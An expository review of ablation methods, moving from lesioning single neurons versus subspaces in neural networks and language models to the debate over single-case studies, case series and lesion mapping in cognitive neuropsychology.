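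Han and colleagues used swapping for their main results. They repeated the experiment with the other methods in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and measured these losses on other tasks in the same domain:

| Domain | Swapping | Averaging | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

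Losses in other domains were smaller with every method, so the selective pattern does not depend on swapping, though the size of the effect does. Swapping violates subtractivity because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Averaging and zeroing are closer to a lesion, and they lowered the model's accuracy by at most 8.5 points. Accuracy may have stayed high because other neurons carry the same information, or because later layers compensated for the damage (self-repair).

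### Superposition

These experiments have treated the neuron as the part to remove, but it may be the wrong part if the network stores features in superposition. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as whether a noun is plural. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity, or direction. The directions overlap, so one neuron contributes to many features. This overlap causes little interference if the features seldom occur together.

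Suppose that two neurons store three features. Feature A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). If we draw these patterns as arrows, they are 120 degrees apart. The table shows how much of each feature remains along its own direction after different ablations:

| What the researcher removes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| neuron 2 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
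| the direction of B | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| the direction of C | 75% | 75% | 0% |

Removing any single neuron impairs B and C equally, so they seem to depend on the same component. But removing B's direction impairs B more than C, and removing C's direction does the reverse. A researcher who tested only single neurons would miss this double dissociation.

### Ablating subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations of this kind. They divided a network's activity into three subspaces (sets of directions), one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. To find the subspaces, they trained a transformation of the activity so that each task's subspace contained enough information to perform that task. They compared three types of transformation. The most restricted only sorts the units into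 groups, the next can also rotate the activity, and the most flexible can stretch and skew it as well. To ablate a subspace, they transformed the activity at every step of the task, set the part in that subspace to zero and reversed the transformation.

They measured the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = smaller targeted loss − larger collateral loss, or 0 if this is negative

A targeted loss is the fall in accuracy on the task that an ablation is meant to impair, and a collateral loss is the fall on the other task. In one experiment, ten networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus:

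| Ablation | Motion correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The targeted losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger collateral loss is 3.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. This is a strong dissociation, because guessing gives 50 per cent correct here and the index could therefore hardly exceed 0.37, although its nominal maximum is 1. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on parts of the network outside the two subspaces, so the network is only partly modular.

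Saha and colleagues also trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks each. They used two versions, which differ in the function that converts a unit's input into its activity. In the softplus version activity is never negative, and in the tanh version it lies between −1 and 1. The researchers then tried to separate two unrelated tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger:

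| Network | Single units | Rotated subspaces | Most flexible subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| motion and colour, tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Researchers who ablated single units would wrongly conclude that the tanh networks have no separate components for these tasks, because the components use the same neurons. Neuron-by-neuron ablation can also make tasks look more separate than they are, if the method of selecting neurons leaves out what the tasks share.

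The method used by Saha and colleagues does not automatically produce a double dissociation. That was a reasonable worry, because the transformations are flexible and the researchers chose among versions of each one partly by how well it separated the tasks. But when they trained the subspaces for motion and colour on shuffled answers, the index fell to 0.01. It also never rose above about 0.05 for pairs of tasks that share their main computation, such as judging the stronger stimulus with and without a delay.

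The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues ablated only the small networks, although they describe grammar and meaning as dissociating under ablation in models such as GPT-2 XL. In the language models, they checked whether sentences with the same grammatical structure were close together in one subspace and paraphrases in the other. A score of 0 meant that a subspace had no advantage, and 1 meant success only in the correct subspace. Sorting the units of GPT-2 XL into groups gave 0 for both grammar and meaning, while the most flexible transformation gave 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

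These scores show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction explained 77 per cent of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Nobody appears to have ablated subspaces in large models and tested the effects on as broad a set of tasks as Han and colleagues used. Such an experiment could use social and physical problems with the same layout and the same possible answers. If ablating the subspace for each kind of problem still impaired only that kind, format could not explain the result, and the losses after ablating everything else would show how much the two kinds of reasoning share.

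## The dispute over whether cognitive neuropsychology has reached its limits

Researchers have begun to damage language models at a time when some psychologists doubt how much more they can learn from patients with brain damage. These psychologists question how cognitive neuropsychology chooses its patients, what kind of theory it builds, and what a double dissociation can prove.

### Rare patients and uneven abilities

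In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* (1995), the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg argued that the evidence for modules comes from an unrepresentative set of patients. Most patients show weak dissociations, with one ability somewhat worse than another. Researchers look through many such patients to find a strong dissociation and often don't report how many they passed over, so the one they find may be a statistical accident.

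Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, give the example of a 2003 study by Bird and colleagues, who looked for patients with Broca's aphasia who formed irregular past tenses, such as "went", better than regular ones. They found 10 among the 50 patients they screened. One in five is too many to dismiss as an accident, but the pattern is not typical of Broca's aphasia.

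Goldberg also objected to generalising from one patient. A strong dissociation proves that such a pattern can exist, which matters if the leading theory had ruled it out, as with K.F. The finding can be generalised to other people only if the universality assumption holds, and Goldberg thought it probably does not.

He used himself as an example. He grew up speaking Russian and moved to the United States as a young adult. When he was tired, he lost English words for household utensils but kept abstract ones, whereas in Russian he lost scientific terms and kept most concrete words. He had never learned the names of many flowers and fish in either language. If he had a stroke, a psychologist might report dissociations that reflected only his personal history.

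Goldberg compared brain damage to a flood that covers the valleys and spares the peaks. Suppose a man could name 95 per cent of tools and 45 per cent of fish before a stroke, and the stroke lowers both scores by 40 points, to 55 and 5 per cent. An examiner who assumes that both scores started at 95 will conclude that the stroke selectively impaired his naming of fish.

A control group partly protects against this mistake. The Crawford-Howell tests take into account that healthy people know fewer fish than tools on average, and how much individuals differ. But the controls have to resemble the patient, so people who speak only English would be a poor comparison for Goldberg. His objection is weaker for K.F., because very few healthy adults can repeat only two digits.

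Goldberg proposed that functions change gradually across the cortex. Damage near the main visual area impairs the recognition of objects by sight, damage near the area for touch impairs recognition by touch, and damage in between impairs tasks that combine the senses. Two patients with damage at opposite ends of this gradient could therefore show a double dissociation even though no boundary separates the two functions. He also claimed that two lesions disrupt similar processes if and only if they are close together. Gerstmann syndrome counts against this claim because its symptoms have little in common but result from damage to areas that are close together.

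### What happens inside the boxes

In 2004 Trevor Harley asked whether cognitive neuropsychology had a future, and his answer was mostly negative. He questioned the assumptions behind single-case studies and doubted that knowing a lesion's location does much to improve theories of cognition. Lambon Ralph (2004), in *Reconnecting Cognitive Neuropsychology*, was more optimistic, but agreed that psychologists had tended to measure progress by collecting fascinating patients and drawing more detailed diagrams.

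Lambon Ralph replies to the doubt about lesions with a case in which information about the brain made a cognitive theory simpler. Two patients with semantic dementia who have lost equal amounts of their knowledge of meanings can differ greatly in naming. In 2001 Lambon Ralph and four colleagues found that naming was worst in patients whose damage was mainly on the left. When they built the difference between left and right into a simple network, damage to meaning alone reproduced the results. The theory therefore didn't need a second impairment, somewhere between meaning and speech, which psychologists would traditionally have used to explain the worse patient's naming.

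Patterson and Plaut (2009), in *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain*, concluded that decades of research had produced "a catalogue of fascinating and highly selective deficits" but little understanding of how the brain works. They blamed the field's reliance on single cases, on dissociations and on diagrams that do not explain how the process in each box works.

A diagram with a box labelled "word meanings" doesn't explain how naming errors change with the severity of semantic dementia. A patient with mild damage may call a zebra a horse. With more damage, patients more often say "animal" or nothing at all. Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology* (2010), describe a network, built by Timothy Rogers and colleagues, that explains this order. Animals have many features in common, so the network's patterns for them are close together, and mild damage can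 make it settle on the pattern for a similar animal. Severe damage leaves only the features that most animals share, or too little to identify anything. The patterns for manufactured objects have fewer close neighbours, so the network, like the patients, fails to name objects at all more often than it does animals.

Patterson and Plaut's complaint that associations are ignored also has a theoretical basis. Lambon Ralph and colleagues point out that if a component serves more than one task, damage to it should impair all of them. In the dual-route cascaded model (DRC), for example, reading exception words and recognising real words both depend on the store of written words. But an association in one patient is weak evidence for a shared store, so a psychologist who studies only single cases can hardly test this prediction.

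### The defence of diagrams and single cases

Coltheart replied in 2010 that Patterson and Plaut might well be right about the brain, but that this didn't matter because the field's main aim is to understand the mind. His reply answers their complaint as they worded it, but it doesn't address the example of a person calling a zebra a horse, because why the person makes that error is a question about the mind.

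Caramazza and Coltheart gave a better answer, arguing that any theory of a complex ability has to divide it into components, including theories from critics of diagrams. The triangle model, which Plaut helped to develop, is divided in this way too. Caramazza and Coltheart also denied that evidence from patients can only help psychologists identify components. Their example is L.B., who made spelling errors after brain damage. When L.B. substituted one letter for another or swapped two letters, consonants replaced only consonants and vowels replaced only vowels. The memory that holds a word's spelling while a person writes it must therefore record whether each letter is a consonant or a vowel, as well as the letters' identity and order. Later studies supported this conclusion about what the component contains, but it doesn't explain how the component retrieves that information.

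Researchers can also derive risky predictions from diagrams, such as the DRC's prediction that people like E.M. could lose word meanings and still read exception words and recognise real words. Davies also argues that psychologists do not demand proof from other kinds of evidence, such as reaction times. These replies answer the charge that diagrams are empty, but not Goldberg's complaint about how researchers select patients.

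Caramazza and Coltheart defended the study of single patients by comparing patients to snowflakes. If a model has n components and m pathways, and damage can affect each separately, there are 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible patterns of damage. With six components and eight pathways, there are 16,384. If all the patterns were equally likely, the next patient would have a 1 in 16,384 chance of matching the last.

But some combinations are much more common than others, because strokes follow the blood supply and semantic dementia usually starts in the same part of the brain. The calculation is a good reason not to average patients' scores, but a weaker reason not to study many patients together, because researchers can also learn from how patients differ.

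### Case series

In a case series, researchers give the same tests to many related patients, keep each person's scores separate and try to explain why they vary. Schwartz and Dell illustrate the advantage with naming errors. Some patients' errors are nearly all semantic, and others' are mostly nonwords. Two such patients seem to have damage to different processes. But when Dell, Schwartz and colleagues plotted the errors of 21 patients in 1997, both types were closely related to how badly the patients named pictures overall. These invented scores follow the same pattern:

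| Impairment | Correct | Semantic errors | Nonwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 5% | 1% |
| Moderate | 55% | 8% | 15% |
| Severe | 10% | 3% | 55% |

The moderate patient makes more semantic errors and fewer nonwords than the severe one. This looks like a cross-over, although the patients differ only in severity. Shallice's test does not exclude it because the test assumes that more damage never improves a score, but semantic errors become rarer when damage is severe. In the two-step model, this happens because a badly damaged system produces nearly random strings of sounds. Most such strings are nonwords, and very few are words related in meaning to the picture.

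The larger series of 94 patients, published in 2006, showed that severity only partly explained the patients' errors. Some patients named pictures poorly but produced far fewer nonwords than their severity implied, which is why the model now has separate parameters for choosing words (*s*) and retrieving sounds (*p*). Nine patients made almost only semantic errors, which the model does not predict. Further tests explained some of these cases, for example by finding damage to the patients' knowledge of meanings, but three remained unexplained. Schwartz and Dell accept that these three may be evidence against the model's assumption of strong feedback. The series therefore identified unusual patients as well as the general trend, and allowed researchers to judge how unusual those patients were.

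It also tested a prediction that could not be tested with a single patient. In the model, a patient who says "mat" for "cat" has either chosen the wrong word, which has to be a noun, or got the sounds wrong, which could equally produce "sat". Choosing the wrong word in this way should be more common when *p* is high compared with *s*, because the sounds of "cat" then strongly activate "mat". Patients with a higher *p* − *s* did produce a larger proportion of nouns among these errors.

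A case series does not remove the problem of selection. The researchers in the 1997 study left out patients who often gave no answer, and these made up most of the patients the model fitted badly. Lambon Ralph and colleagues consider this reasonable because the researchers stated the limit openly. But Van Orden and his colleagues had objected to the same practice in the search for pure cases.

### When a patient contradicts a correlation

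The choice of patients can also create a misleading correlation. In 2006 Crisp and Lambon Ralph studied 12 people with phonological or deep dyslexia. Those who read nonwords worst also tended to do worst on speech-sound tasks that involved no print. Crisp and Lambon Ralph concluded that the problem with speech sounds caused the reading problem.

Nickels, Howard and Best, in *On the use of different methodologies in cognitive neuropsychology* (2012), objected that everyone in the sample had a reading disorder, so no one who had the same difficulty with sounds but read normally could have taken part. H.B., for example, scored as poorly on tasks with sounds as many people with phonological dyslexia, but he read nonwords with normal speed and accuracy. Causation could even run the other way, with the reading disorder lowering scores on these tasks, because healthy people use spelling to help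 them manipulate sounds.

J.H., whom Jeremy Tree and Janice Kay described in 2006, had the opposite pattern, with poor nonword reading but no corresponding problem with sounds. Lambon Ralph and colleagues find this case less convincing. On the one test of nonwords that both studies used, J.H. scored 58 per cent, the same as the best of Crisp and Lambon Ralph's 12 patients. J.H. may have had a mild impairment, and only a series of patients who all took the same tests could settle this.

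H.B.'s case is strong evidence that difficulty with sounds does not always impair nonword reading, but such difficulty could still be a common cause of the impairment. A single exception is enough to refute a claim about every patient, but a theory that allows for differences between people is compatible with some exceptions.

### Lesion maps, blood vessels and dementia

Researchers also use case series to study the brain. In 2009 Schwartz and colleagues mapped the lesions of 64 people with aphasia. After adjusting for how well each person understood words, they found that semantic errors in naming were associated with damage to the front of the left temporal lobe. Databases of such cases now include many hundreds of stroke patients.

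More patients do not necessarily make such maps accurate. As Parr and colleagues explain, blood vessels determine which regions strokes damage together, so a region can appear to cause a deficit when it does not. Suppose that damage to region A or region C causes a deficit, and that region B lies between them and has no role in it. Of 100 patients, 20 have damage to A and B, 20 have damage to B and C, and 60 have damage elsewhere:

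| Region | Impaired when the region is damaged | Impaired when it is intact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

A map that tests one region at a time will wrongly identify region B. Data from another thousand patients with the same arterial layout would only strengthen the statistical support for this error, while one patient with damage only to B would reveal it. In 2014 Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues analysed 581 strokes and found that real patterns of damage are likely to make lesion maps identify the wrong location in this way. They recommended methods that consider the whole pattern of damage at once.

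Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced in 2015, is used to study why damage in different places can cause the same symptom. Researchers use scans of healthy people to map the regions that are normally active in step with each patient's damaged area, then look for regions that the maps share. In 2020 Alessandro Salvalaggio and colleagues found that connections estimated in this way predicted stroke patients' deficits poorly compared with the location of the damage. More recently, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that the method tends to find similar networks for very different conditions, because every map comes from the same set of healthy connections. A region with strong connections to most of the brain will tend to appear whatever the symptom.

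Silveri notes that strokes usually spare the tip of the left temporal lobe, so researchers recognised its role in language only recently, through semantic dementia. She argues that degenerative diseases spread through connected networks, which makes patients with the same disease more alike than stroke patients and their shared symptoms more informative. This similarity makes an accidental association between symptoms less likely but does not rule it out, because connected areas can have different functions. Supporters of the DRC can therefore still attribute the reading errors in semantic dementia to the spread of the disease.

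### Three conclusions about the field's limits

If critics mean that inferences from patients are invalid, the evidence does not support them. Goldberg himself accepted that some isolated dissociations are useful if other evidence supports them or they prove common after similar damage. H.B.'s scores are valid evidence against a specific claim about reading, even if he is not typical.

A different conclusion is that the method was valid but has yielded what it can. The evidence shows that research on single patients has declined, but not that the method is exhausted. In 2002 the editor of a special issue of the journal *Aphasiology* noted with some surprise that every article submitted described more than one patient. Silveri reported in 2025 that some researchers consider the single-case approach in decline, though she still thinks evidence from patients should take priority over brain imaging.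 The abstract of *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For?*, a talk from the Harvard laboratory where Caramazza works, says that the field has produced significant insights but that "progress has been slow". Researchers may have moved to case series because these answer more of their questions, and a field that progresses slowly can still have more to discover.

The most plausible criticism is that patients are now informative only when combined with explicit models, but whether this is true depends on the question. Researchers did not need a simulation to learn from L.B. that spelling memory distinguishes vowels from consonants. But explaining why semantic errors first increase and then decrease would be much harder without a model that makes errors.

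Harley's article raised the worry that such models are flexible enough to fit anything, but they can fail to fit data. In 1995, Nickels and Howard worked out that an earlier version of the two-step model implied a positive correlation across patients between the proportion of semantic errors and the proportion of sound errors that form real words. They did not find this correlation in their patients.

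The worry is more serious when modellers can adjust the simulated person as well as the damage. *A single-system account of semantic and lexical deficits in five semantic dementia patients* (Dilkina, McClelland and Plaut, 2008) reproduced the usual link between naming and reading in semantic dementia, along with exceptions like patient E.M., by varying how well the simulated person read before the illness and where the damage fell. Nobody had measured how well the real patients read before they became ill. Researchers could get such measurements by testing a large group of healthy older people and following those who later develop the disease.
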